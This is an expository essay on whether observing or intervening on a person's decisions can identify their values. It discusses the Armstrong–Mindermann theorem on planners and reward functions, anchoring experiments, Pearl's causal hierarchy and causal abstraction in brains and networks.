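# Can interventions on a person's decision process reveal what the person values?

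## Values, rationality and the kinds of evidence about a decision

People judge what others value largely from what they choose. Economists formalise this as revealed preference, and computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a person's goals from a record of their behaviour. Both approaches are limited because people err, often in systematic ways. A choice therefore depends on both what the person wants and how well they think, and an observer who sees only the choice cannot separate the two. One proposed remedy is to intervene in the decision, such as by giving the person more information, more time or a calmer moment to decide, and see whether the choice changes. Whether this can reveal what a person values is a question for economics, psychology, computer science and moral philosophy.

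Suppose a woman is bidding for a box of Belgian chocolates. The seller has her write down the last two digits of her social security number, 88, and say whether she would pay $88 for the box. She says no, then names $20 as the most she would pay. If her number had ended in 12, she would have said $10. Does she prefer to pay more after seeing a high number, or is she making a mistake?

The example simplifies a real experiment. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, books, computer accessories and chocolates. The students said whether they would buy each product for a dollar figure equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the highest price they would pay. A random device decided which answer would govern a real sale, so careless answers could cost them money. Students with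 digits in the lowest fifth offered $9.55 on average for the chocolates, and those in the highest fifth offered $20.64. For a cordless keyboard, the averages were about $16 and $56. Almost all the students still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they ranked the two products consistently even though their prices varied with the digits.

Ignorance of the product does not seem to explain the effect. In a second experiment, participants heard an unpleasant sound, then named the payment they would require to hear it again. Those who had first considered a hypothetical payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents.

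Most people would call the chocolate bid a mistake, but the data alone don't show that it is one. The philosopher Armstrong makes this point in a short essay, *Three anchorings*, by comparing the bid with two other cases. In one, a polite seller and a very rude seller offer the same chocolates, and buyers presumably pay the rude one less. In the other, one batch is delicious and the other disgusting, and buyers pay more for the delicious batch. In all three cases, changing a single detail changes the price. Armstrong predicts that nearly everyone would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of taste a preference, and that people would disagree about the rudeness. He reports no experiment on these reactions, though his predictions are hard to doubt. He hopes to tell the cases apart using the internal models that people have of themselves and of one another.

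### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the problem an exact form. They describe a person with three objects:

- A reward function R stands in for the person's values. It gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, which measures how good the action is by the person's own lights.
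- A policy π is the complete map from situations to the person's choices.
- A planner p is the function that turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's rationality and all of the person's biases.

A decomposition of the person's policy π is a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function that together reproduce the person's behaviour, so that p(R) = π. The observer has to pick the right decomposition.

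In this set-up, the observer already knows the person's whole policy and can predict their choice in every situation, so watching them would reveal nothing new. Real observers know less, since they see a few choices and guess at the rest. The policy's simple form does not restrict the result much, because a "situation" can include the person's whole history.

Even so, the observer learns nothing about the reward function. The first half of Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem runs:

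For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The first half of the theorem holds because we can define a planner p that outputs π for every reward function, so p(R) = π for any R. The second half states that for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so.

This ambiguity is worse than those already known in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every number in a reward function leaves the person's choices unchanged, but this is harmless because their preferences are unchanged too. Other ambiguities arise because an observer has seen a rational person act in too few environments, and observing more environments can remove them. More environments cannot help here because the policy already specifies what the person would do in all of them. It also specifies what the person would do after an advertisement, a drug or brain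 surgery, so the theorem extends to interventions.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe the practical stakes in terms of regret, the gap between the best result available under a given reward function and the result someone actually gets. If an assistant tries to serve a person without assuming anything about the person's planner, then whatever it does, its regret will be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour.

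Some decompositions that fit are plainly silly, and they matter because they are so easy to build. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate ones, which they construct directly from the policy, and a general recipe for reversing the sign of any decomposition. Applied to a buyer who bids $10 after a low number and $20 after a high one, they look like this:

| Decomposition | Reward function | Planner |
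|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A bid is better the closer it comes to $15, whatever number she has seen | Aims for the best bid, then drifts $5 towards the number |
| Indifferent | Every bid has reward 0 | Outputs her actual bids, whatever the reward function |
| Greedy | Her actual bids have reward 1, all others 0 | Picks the bid with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | Her actual bids have reward −1, all others 0 | Picks the bid with the lowest immediate reward |
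| Sign-reversed anchoring | A bid is better the further it lies from $15 | Reverses the sign of the reward function, then proceeds as in the anchoring row |

All five rows give the same bids. In the indifferent row, she wants nothing. In the greedy row, she is perfectly rational and likes to bid high after high numbers, which is the "taste" reading of the chocolate case. The construction in the last row works for any decomposition. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of the reward function and then applies p, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and the same behavior fits both a person who competently seeks something and a person who hates it and always fails to avoid it.

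### Why simplicity does not remove them

Scientists often deal with silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. Applying p to R yields the policy in one easy step, so no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate decompositions are just the policy plus a short instruction ("output this" or "reward exactly this"), so they are close to the minimum. Reversing the signs adds only a few symbols, so a preference for simplicity cannot separate what a person wants from its exact opposite. This result holds for any programming language in which those added instructions are short, though a contrived language could give the sensible decomposition the shortest program. Counting the program's running time as well as its length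 does not help. Banning the three degenerate pairs by name does not help either, because one can always build a hybrid that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the others.

The argument so far is close to a proof. But a preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate decompositions only if the sensible one is more complex, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their arguments for this "mostly qualitative" and state the conclusion as a conjecture. A sensible decomposition has to record the size of every bias in every situation, including why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to settle what counts as rational, and views on that differ between cultures, within them and over time. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave participants the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and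 some changed their minds after hearing an argument. There is also no known simple rule for inferring values from behaviour, despite a very long search.

These are good reasons to think that a sensible decomposition is complicated, but weaker reasons to think that it is more complicated than the shortest description of the policy, which is what matters here. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might use something like the person's real values and biases. Physics also allows degenerate theories, which put the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions, yet few physicists conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. The conjecture is therefore open, but the sign-reversal result does not depend on it. Because of that result alone, an observer who relies only on simplicity cannot tell whether the buyer wants her money or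 wants to get rid of it.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that the observer lacks a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a value or a mistake that cannot be derived from observations alone. One example is the assumption that a number on a form does not change what chocolate is worth to the person. They compare their theorem to Hume's point that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be without a further premise. Yet people routinely interpret one another and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions of this kind.

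Existing methods make such assumptions too. Revealed preference assumes that the person chooses what she prefers. Much of inverse reinforcement learning assumes noisy rationality, meaning that the person takes better actions more often than worse ones and errs only at random. This assumption fails when the errors are systematic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the difficulty of identifying rewards from demonstrations as one reason to train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour instead. But Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that this too requires a model of how people's stated preferences arise from their reward functions. That model is still an assumption about people, though it may be a milder one.

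### Three levels of causal evidence

So far the observer has considered only the person's choices. A causal model would also describe the process that produces them. It is a set of variables and mechanisms that specifies how each variable would respond if others were set from outside, and it can be used to answer questions that a record of behaviour cannot. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts such questions into three levels.

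Observation is the lowest level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. An observer records how often people who happen to be angry choose A, written P(A | angry). Intervention is the next level. Someone makes people angry, so that their anger no longer depends on its usual causes, and records how often they choose A, which Pearl writes P(A | do(angry)). Counterfactuals, the highest level, concern what the same person would have chosen at the same moment had something been different. An example is whether someone who was calm and chose A would still have chosen A if she had been angry. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), interventions typically concern what would happen if someone acted, while counterfactuals concern how events that have already taken place could have gone differently.

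*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines the levels precisely. In its causal models, background variables are set outside the model and determine everything specific to the individual. Each remaining variable has a mechanism, a function that computes it from other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a constant. Answering a counterfactual means keeping only the background values consistent with what happened, making the same replacement, and recomputing the result.

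An invented drug in their chapter shows how much the levels can differ. The drug does harm on average, since 25% of patients would survive if officials gave it to everyone and 40% would survive if they withheld it from everyone. Yet 74% of patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who do not, because doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that appears only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, only about 2% would have lived had they taken it. This last figure is calculated from the mechanisms, and no experiment could measure it directly because those patients have already died.

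Comparing the decisions of angry and calm people does not isolate the effect of anger, because the two groups also differ in other ways. For example, someone whom a shopkeeper has just cheated is angry and also has a good reason to shop elsewhere. An experimenter can separate the emotion from the reason by making a randomly chosen half of a group angry.

Suppose the experimenter does so, offers everyone a choice between A and B, and finds that half of the calm people choose A and half of the angry people choose A. It looks as though anger makes no difference. But the result fits two very different accounts of the people in the group:

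| Choice when calm | Choice when angry | Share if anger affects nobody | Share if anger flips everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50% | 0% |
| B | B | 50% | 0% |
| A | B | 0% | 50% |
| B | A | 0% | 50% |

The data also fit every case in between. Let q be the share of people who choose A when calm and B when angry. Since the total choosing A is the same in both states, an equal share must choose B when calm and A when angry, so q can be anything from 0 to one half. Studying a larger group would make the two observed halves more precise but would not narrow the range of q.

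*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2021) gives a medical example. If 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it, the drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save one patient in ten and kill a different one in ten. A trial that compares calm and angry choices leaves the same ambiguity, but it does limit the possibilities. Let a be the share of people who choose A when calm, b the share who choose A when angry, and q the share who would choose A when calm but not when angry. Then q is at least a − b (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and 1 − b. If a and b are both one half, q can be anywhere from 0 to one half.

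Within the experiment, then, only rerunning the same person in both states would distinguish the two accounts. But Mueller and Pearl show that data from people who choose for themselves which state to be in can sometimes distinguish them too. Suppose the experimenter lets people from the same population decide whether to choose now, while angry, or later, when calm. If 70% of them choose A, anger must affect somebody, because if it affected nobody, 50% would choose A regardless of who waited. In Mueller and Pearl's worked example, a drug raises survival by 28 percentage points among both men and women in a randomised trial. Adding the data on free choices implies that the drug harms no women, but saves 49% of men and kills 21%. The method assumes that people respond to a state in the same way whether they chose it or an experimenter put them in it, which is more plausible for taking a drug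 than for being angry.

Experimenters usually test the same person twice as a substitute for rerunning a decision. This is often reasonable, but the person is slightly different by the second test. Ariely and colleagues think that people's valuations are malleable at first and then settle, because the first decision serves as a precedent for later ones. Someone who calmly chose A on Monday may choose A in anger on Tuesday because she remembers Monday's choice.

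The experiment also doesn't establish that the chocolate buyer herself would have said $10 had her number ended in 12. It compared different students with different numbers, so it shows only that higher numbers raised bids on average. Some students may have ignored their number while others followed it closely.

With a causal model of the person's brain, an observer could calculate the result of the rerun. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost never settle questions at a higher one, but that anyone who knows the mechanisms can simulate them to work out any causal fact. They also think that a full model is out of reach in many practical settings. Some people are sceptical of counterfactuals, the top level, and *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) argues for deciding how to treat individuals without them. Granting the observer both a perfect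 brain model and meaningful counterfactuals is therefore a large assumption, but a useful one, because any uncertainty about values that remains does not come from a lack of causal knowledge.

### What one can change, and what might follow

An experimenter, or someone running a simulation of the buyer's brain, could intervene on several things.

- The environment: the options, their prices and their consequences. Offer her a different box, or make her resell the one she buys.
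- Information: tell her what the shop charges, or remind her that the digits have nothing to do with chocolate.
- Time: have her bid within five seconds, or after a week.
- Emotional state: let her bid when she is angry, frightened or calm.
- Internal brain variables: stimulate a region or give her a drug. In a simulation, set any variable in the model directly, including the one that carries the number into her bid, if there is one.

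Most changes to the environment alter the options she chooses between. The rest alter her condition, meaning the circumstances in which she chooses. The distinction matters because her bids can differ between boxes without conflicting. If she bids differently for the same box, her bids in at least two conditions conflict, and someone has to decide how to interpret that.

Progress can be tracked with the identified set, which contains all the reward functions, or all the decompositions, that are compatible with the evidence and the assumptions. The range from 0 to one half for q is a simpler identified set, for a share of people. For the buyer's values, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that, given her entire policy and no assumptions, the identified set contains every reward function. If we assume that she is perfectly rational, the set shrinks, but it still includes a taste for high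 numbers and now excludes the anchoring account. If we assume instead that the number cannot affect what the chocolates are worth to her, the set excludes the taste for high numbers. Both assumptions shrink the set without any new evidence.

The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that the answer would be no, unless there were also a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns its beliefs, preferences and biases. The question is whether interventions can provide some of the same information. If the buyer would bid $15 when informed, unhurried and calm, that might shrink the identified set for her values. Or it might only add another row to her policy. That row would count as her real valuation only if someone first judged those conditions to be ideal, which may be the kind of value judgement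 the evidence was supposed to replace.

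## Why interventions alone leave every assignment of values possible

Suppose the observer can rerun the chocolate buyer's decision in any condition and see what she would have done at the same moment had she been calm, hurried, angry or better informed. The observer then has a family of policies, one for each condition, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerned a single policy. Every reward function can still account for the whole family, so the extra observations rule none out, and the proof barely changes. This extension follows from their theorem, but they did not publish it.

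### One policy for each condition

Let c stand for a condition and π_c for the policy the person follows in it. The planner now takes the condition as a second input, so it can be careful when she is calm and careless when she is angry. A decomposition (p, R) fits the evidence if p(R, c) = π_c in every condition. Then:

For every family of policies π_c and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R, c) = π_c for every c.

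As before, a planner that ignores the reward function is enough. It now needs a list of policies, with one entry for each condition.

That planner is only a lookup table, but interventions also fail to rule out sign reversal, which applies to accounts that people take seriously. If we reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward function in the best possible psychological account of the buyer, it still predicts the same choices in every condition, so an account on which she wants the opposite of everything fits just as well.

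The original theorem covers most interventions without the extension, because a situation in it can include the person's whole history. The buyer's policy already specifies what she bids after someone tells her what the shop charges, after an insult makes her angry, or when a clock hurries her. An observer who knows her policy therefore learns nothing new from interventions that reach her through her senses.

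Intervening on internal variables does add information. If someone stimulates a region of her brain, or sets the variable that carries the number into her bid, she may choose differently after seeing and hearing exactly the same things. A policy defined only on what she has seen and heard can't represent that difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann come close to covering such cases in an appendix on manipulation. They attach a switch to every state. When it is off, the person follows her usual policy. When it is on, someone has overridden her behaviour, perhaps with a drug or coercive brain surgery, and she acts as if she were maximising some other reward function. They find three decompositions that fit:

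- She is rational throughout, and her values change with the switch.
- Her values stay the same, but she pursues them only when the switch is off.
- Her values change with the switch, and the override happens to make her do exactly what the new values recommend.

The data do rule out a fourth combination, in which her values and her rationality both stay the same, because she would then behave the same way in both halves. Interventions can therefore refute some claims about a person.

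The second decomposition matches the intuition that someone has forced her. But Armstrong and Mindermann consider only two planners here. Another possible planner is rational when the switch is on and ignores her values when it is off. Pairing it with the other reward function fits the same behaviour, but implies that her drugged choices are the ones that reflect her values.

### A small case in full

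An example with two options and three conditions is small enough to count. Suppose the buyer can either buy the box for $18 (A) or keep her money (B), and the observer sees her choose when calm, when hurried and when angry. Her reward function reduces to a ranking, since she prefers either A or B. In each condition, her planner turns the ranking into a choice by one of four rules:

| Rule | Choice if she prefers A | Choice if she prefers B |
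|---|---|---|
| Follow the preference | A | B |
| Reverse the preference | B | A |
| Always A | A | A |
| Always B | B | B |

No other rule is possible unless she chooses at random. The rule can differ between conditions, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. Each planner can be paired with either of the two rankings, which makes 128 decompositions.

Suppose she keeps her money when calm. If she prefers A, her rule when calm must be "reverse" or "always B". If she prefers B, it must be "follow" or "always B". Either way, two of the four rules remain possible, so 64 decompositions remain, 32 for each ranking. She then buys the box when hurried, which halves the number to 32, and again when angry, which halves it to 16, eight for each ranking.

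The observer has narrowed the possible decompositions from 128 to 16 but has learned nothing about what she prefers, because those 16 still include both rankings. More conditions would not change this. With n conditions there are 2 × 4ⁿ possible decompositions, and observing n choices leaves 2ⁿ for each ranking. An experimenter could therefore truthfully report that an intervention had eliminated nearly every explanation of someone's behaviour, and still know no more about that person's values than before.

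The observer does learn some conditional facts, such as that if the person prefers A, she fails to choose it when calm. These facts would be useful to someone who already knew her preference.

Counting decompositions is not the same as weighing them, and an observer might reasonably think some rules more likely than others. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the probability of a policy given a reward function is undefined until someone assigns probabilities to the planners. In the small case, let f be the probability that she follows her preference in a given condition, r the probability that she reverses it, and a the probability that she chooses A regardless. She then chooses A with probability f + a if she prefers A, and r + a if she prefers B. Seeing her choose A multiplies the odds that she prefers A by

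(f + a) / (r + a).

If f equals r, this ratio is 1 and her choices never change the odds. Her behaviour is evidence about her preference only for an observer who already thinks that people follow their preferences either more or less often than they reverse them.

### What each assumption identifies

Now add assumptions to the 16 decompositions that survived.

| Assumption | Decompositions left | She prefers A | She prefers B |
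|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| The calm choice follows the preference | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| At least two of the three choices follow the preference | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both of the above | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She never reverses her preference | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| She never reverses it, and follows it at least once | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If her calm choice follows her preference, she prefers to keep her money. Four decompositions remain because the observer still can't tell whether hurry and anger each reverse her preference or make her buy regardless, but she prefers to keep her money in all four. If most of her choices follow her preference, she prefers the chocolates. The two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions from the same three choices, so they can't both be true, but her behaviour doesn't show which is false.

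Banning reversal leaves both rankings possible, even if we also assume that she follows her preference at least once. Together, these assumptions would show that she prefers A if she had chosen A in all three conditions. But they can't settle her preference when her choices conflict, which is when an observer most needs them.

The same is true of assumptions about probability. Suppose the observer starts with even odds that she prefers A or B, and thinks that in each condition, independently, she follows her preference with probability 60%, chooses A regardless with probability 20% and chooses B regardless with probability 20%. Given her three choices, the odds are then 4 to 1 that she prefers A. If the observer trusts her calm choice more and changes the figures for that condition to 90%, 5% and 5%, the odds become 16 to 19, slightly in favour of B.

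Economists have studied richer versions of this problem. In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2012) consider a person whose ranking of the same options changes with circumstances irrelevant to her interests. The analyst specifies a distortion function, which lists, for each possible true ranking, the rankings the person might display. The analyst then keeps the true rankings that could have produced every ranking she displayed.

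In one of their examples, someone ranks four options as w, x, y, z on one occasion and z, x, y, w on another. She puts x above y both times. Suppose that whenever her answer reverses two options from her true ranking, it also reverses everything ranked between them. If her true ranking were w, x, y, z, the second answer would reverse w and y, so it should also have reversed x, giving y, x, w. But she gave x, y, w. The other rankings with x above y fail for similar reasons. Only w, y, x, z and z, y, x, w fit both answers, and both put y above x. So if the analyst's assumption about her mistakes is right, even a preference that she displays in every condition can be the opposite of her true one.

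Rubinstein and Salant point out that such assumptions are testable, because an analyst can reject a distortion function if no true ranking would produce the data under it. But several distortion functions can pass this test and imply different preferences, as the two assumptions about the chocolate buyer did.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, add assumptions one at a time for a population instead of a single person. Suppose 40% of customers let a company use their data when they must opt in, and 65% do when they are included unless they opt out. Goldin and Reck assume that the default does not change what customers prefer, and that the customers who face each default are comparable. They also assume that anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers that option, and that making an option the default never causes anyone to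 reject it. It follows that 40% would share their data under either default and prefer to do so, and 35% prefer not to. The other 25% would follow whichever default they faced. The assumptions don't determine what this group prefers, so the proportion of all customers who prefer to share could be anywhere from 40% to 65%.

Much less follows without the last assumption. Suppose 60% of people refuse under each of two frames. Perhaps 20% always refuse, 40% accept only under the first frame and 40% accept only under the second. If everyone whose choice depends on the frame would prefer to accept, then 80% of the population prefers to accept, even though most people refuse under each frame. The assumption about consistent choosers can also fail, as Goldin and Reck acknowledge, when people make the same mistake under every frame and so follow the rule "always A".

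If we assume what a person values, we can also infer other things about them. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes a theorem about an agent whose goal is known. If the agent chooses well enough across a range of interventions on its environment, we can recover its causal model of that environment from its choices. We can't recover the goal and the model together without further assumptions, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

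### Armstrong's information argument

Armstrong has another way of explaining why behaviour falls short, which is that a person's values and biases together contain more information than her policy does. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, imagines someone bidding for milk and dark chocolate in an auction that gives her a reason to bid what the chocolate is worth to her. The announcer first mentions a number, then describes the milk chocolate as "sweet" or the dark as "sour". Her bids are higher for milk chocolate, and they drift towards the number. Six accounts fit:

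| What she values | What biases her bids |
|---|---|
| Milk chocolate | The number |
| Milk chocolate, and naming prices close to numbers she has just heard | Nothing |
| Dark chocolate | The number, and the connotations of "sweet" and "sour" |
| Dark chocolate, and naming prices close to numbers she has just heard | The connotations |
| Dark chocolate, and eating things with pleasant descriptions | The number |
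| Dark chocolate, naming nearby prices, and pleasant descriptions | Nothing |

In four of the six accounts, she likes dark chocolate better even though she bids more for milk. Her policy is the same in all six, so singling out one account requires information that the policy doesn't contain. If the six are equally likely, this takes about 2.6 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

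Similarly, in the small case, picking one of the 128 decompositions takes seven bits. Her three choices supply three of them, so four are still missing, including the one that specifies whether she prefers A or B.

Armstrong's argument shows that behaviour does not logically imply a decomposition, but a reasonable person might still infer one. Every theory contains more information than the data behind it, and physicists still infer laws that cover experiments nobody has run. However, when two physical theories disagree about an experiment, someone could in principle run it. Here the observer already knows the result of every experiment whose outcome is a choice, including the surgical ones, and the competing accounts agree on all of them.

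Armstrong considers a seemingly helpful experiment in which the bidder picks the number that the announcer mentions. If she enjoys naming prices near that number, she should pick a low one so that she can enjoy herself and pay little. If the number biases her and she knows it, she should pick the amount she would have bid anyway. If it biases her without her knowing, she might pick at random.

Suppose she picks the amount she would have bid anyway. Most people would conclude that the number had been biasing her. But someone who thinks she has no biases can add another taste to her reward function, such as one for naming her honest valuation when asked to pick a number. This sounds contrived because we assume that people want money, value one dollar much like another, and are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong thinks these assumptions are true of people, but he argues that an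 observer has to make them before the experiment and can't get them from its results.

He also argues that full rationality would be the simpler explanation of all the data. Only this part of his argument depends on the open conjecture about complexity.

### Can ordinary psychology supply the assumption?

Ruling out absurd planners requires an extra assumption, even though no psychologist would accept a planner that ignores what a person wants or one that pursues the opposite in every condition. This is the reply to the objection that the theorem holds only because it allows such planners. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think such assumptions are unreasonable, and they hope that a few minimal ones, together with enough data, will be sufficient. The disagreement is about whether these assumptions are psychological claims or value judgements. "People usually choose what they want" sounds like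 ordinary psychology and isn't obviously a value judgement.

We usually trust psychological theories because they predict behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that infer preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward. It describes a model of the Danish car market, which Gillingham and colleagues fitted to behaviour under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The model implies that a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax would raise revenue, cut pollution and make most Danes better off. If Denmark changed its taxes, sales figures would test the model's predictions about which cars people buy, but not whether the buyers were better off, because a different decomposition could predict the same sales and imply that many buyers were making a mistake.

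*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a similar distinction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires to predict what it will do. The essay contrasts this with a "preference stance", which people take to find out what someone wants so that they can provide it. Predicting someone's choices does not guarantee finding out what they want. All 16 surviving accounts of the chocolate buyer predict her choices perfectly, but half of them would lead a helpful friend to give her the wrong thing.

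A better defence of ordinary psychology appeals to what the word "preference" means. If a ranking doesn't guide someone's choices under any condition, there seems to be little reason to call it her preference. This seems to be a point about the concept, so people with very different moral views could accept it. This requirement excludes the planner that ignores the reward function, and probably universal sign reversal too.

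That helps, but it doesn't settle the cases where conditions conflict. Even if the buyer never reverses her preference and follows it at least once, four decompositions remain, and they disagree about what she wants. Defining a preference as whatever guides most of her choices doesn't resolve the disagreement, because "most" depends on how the observer lists the conditions. If the list is calm, hurried and angry, she buys the chocolates in two of three conditions. If the observer splits calm into calm at home, in the shop and after a night's sleep, and she keeps her money in all three, she buys them in only two of five. Psychologists can describe how these conditions differ, but deciding how much each one counts requires a further principle.

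The economist Bernheim described a related circularity in 2016. Economists often identify mistakes as choices that conflict with a person's true preferences, then infer her true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. He thinks models that separate preferences from the process of choosing can be compelling in some settings, but that in many others, economists who use them have to take strong positions about that process with too little basis. Goldin and Reck add that conclusions about welfare often depend on which model the researcher picks, when researchers can hardly tell the models apart using the available observations.

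Bernheim also questions whether there is a single ranking to find. He suspects that people weigh the different aspects of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that the weights depend on the context. The buyer might then have no settled view about the chocolates until someone offers them to her, and might form one view when calm and another when angry. If so, assuming that one reward function lies behind all her choices would be a psychological mistake. Dropping that assumption would only enlarge the identified set, because her values could then differ between conditions.

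Part of the dispute is about words, because Armstrong and Mindermann's term "normative assumption" covers claims about what "preference" means and how minds work, as well as judgements about which choices deserve respect. An experimenter can test whether anger makes the buyer forget what the shop charges. If it does, the claim that her angry choice fails to reflect her values adds no prediction about her behaviour, so observing more of her choices could not settle it. Evidence about the mechanism that produces her choices might help, since two accounts can predict all the same choices but describe different processes in her brain.

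## What causal structure inside the brain rules out

A planner that ignores what a person wants and looks up each choice in a list can fit everything she does, but we would be surprised to find such a list in her brain. We could therefore apply a stricter test and require a decomposition to describe the mechanism behind her choices as well as the choices themselves. If the chocolate buyer has a reward function in this sense, something in her brain represents it, and intervening on that representation should change her bids in the way the planner specifies.

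Mechanisms contain information that behaviour does not, at least in artificial neural networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 networks that all reach 100% accuracy but differ in the size of the smallest group of components that reliably carries the relevant variable. That group has two components in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one, and these differences could not have been learned from the networks' answers.

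### What it takes to carry out a computation

The claim that a brain contains a planner and a reward function is a claim that it carries out a certain computation. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that claims of this kind are too easy to satisfy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts the debate. On the simple view that Putnam and Searle attacked, an object carries out a computation if we can pair its successive states with the computation's successive steps. A rock warming in the sun passes through three slightly different states in three seconds. If we pair those states with "sees the number 88", "thinks about chocolate" and "bids $20", the simple view implies that the rock has carried out the computation of bidding for the box.

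David Chalmers replied that the object must also have the right causal structure. Each variable in the computation must have its own part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the computation specifies, even in circumstances that never arise. The rock fails this test because if someone put it into a state named "sees the number 12", it would not go on to a state named "bids $10".

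Geiger and colleagues make the requirement exact with a relation called causal abstraction. Let L be a detailed causal model of a system, such as a brain described neuron by neuron, and let H be a simpler model, such as one with beliefs and preferences. One map, τ, translates states of L into states of H, and another, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The simple model is faithful to the system if

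τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Here L_i is the detailed model after the intervention, and "Run" gives the values that all the variables then take. In other words, we can intervene on the neurons, let the brain run and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and run the simple model. Both routes must end in the same place.

Geiger and colleagues' worked example is a task with two pairs of items, where the right output is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The simple model compares the items within each pair, then compares the two results. In a network they build by hand, two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first pair. Both neurons are zero when the items match, and one is positive when they differ. So τ can translate "these two neurons are equal" as "the first pair matches".

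To test the translation, a researcher can give the network a first pair whose members differ and a second whose members match, so that it outputs "no". The researcher then overwrites the two neurons with their values from another run, in which the first pair matched. The output should switch to "yes", because setting "the first pair matches" to true does this in the simple model.

### Switching the preference itself

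A test like this could reveal something about the buyer that her choices can't. In the small case with three conditions, she kept her money when calm and bought the box when hurried and when angry. That left 16 possible decompositions, eight for each ranking. So many remained because each rule also specifies what she would choose if her preference were different, which nobody observed.

Suppose the observer finds the variable in her brain that carries her preference. It has two settings, and it has the same setting in all three conditions. Switching it shows what she would do with the other preference. Here are four of the eight possible results:

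| Conditions in which switching the variable changes her choice | Decompositions left | What follows if she never reverses her preference |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2, one for each ranking | No decomposition fits |
| Calm only | 2, one for each ranking | She prefers to keep her money |
| Hurried and angry only | 2, one for each ranking | She prefers the chocolates |
| None | 2, one for each ranking | She may prefer either |

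Any result of switching the variable cuts the 16 decompositions to two, which makes a weak assumption, the ban on reversal, much more powerful. When the observer had only her choices, the ban left six decompositions, and they disagreed about what she wants. If switching the variable changes her choice only when she is calm, the ban leaves one. Her hurried and angry choices then don't depend on her preference, which is a good reason to disregard them.

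Both rankings remain possible in every row because the observer can't tell which setting of the variable means "prefers the chocolates". So this test doesn't rule out sign reversal either. The example also assumes that the observer has found the right variable, and finding it may be harder than labelling its settings.

### Attributing beliefs and values to a brain

June Ku has proposed a procedure that would both find the variables and label them. She wrote it as a computer program, on the supposition that unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult brains in it, are available. For each brain, the program looks for a decision algorithm, which describes the person in terms of degrees of belief, preferences and a way of acting on them. Ku sets three criteria:

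- The algorithm's structure must match the causal processes in the brain. Here she draws on Chalmers.
- It should compress the person's behaviour, which means giving a short description of how she responds to all possible inputs.
- It should be charitable, making her beliefs and preferences coherent and her actions a sensible way of pursuing them.

The program then works out what the beliefs and preferences are about. The simplest ones refer only to the person's own sensations, and others combine these logically and causally, such as "the cause of this sensation". A later stage idealises the person's values by the person's own standards.

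Each criterion rules out an account that the others might allow. Requiring a match with the brain's causal processes rules out the list of choices, unless the buyer's brain contains one. Charity rules out the buyer who wants the opposite of everything and always fails to get it. But charity alone would also favour the account on which the buyer makes no mistakes and simply likes to bid high after high numbers. Compression may or may not count against that odd taste, since Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that full rationality gives the shorter description. The interpretation of her bid could therefore depend on how much weight the program gives to charity, and her brain doesn't contain that weight. Charity looks like a normative assumption, though a fairly mild one that most people make about one another.

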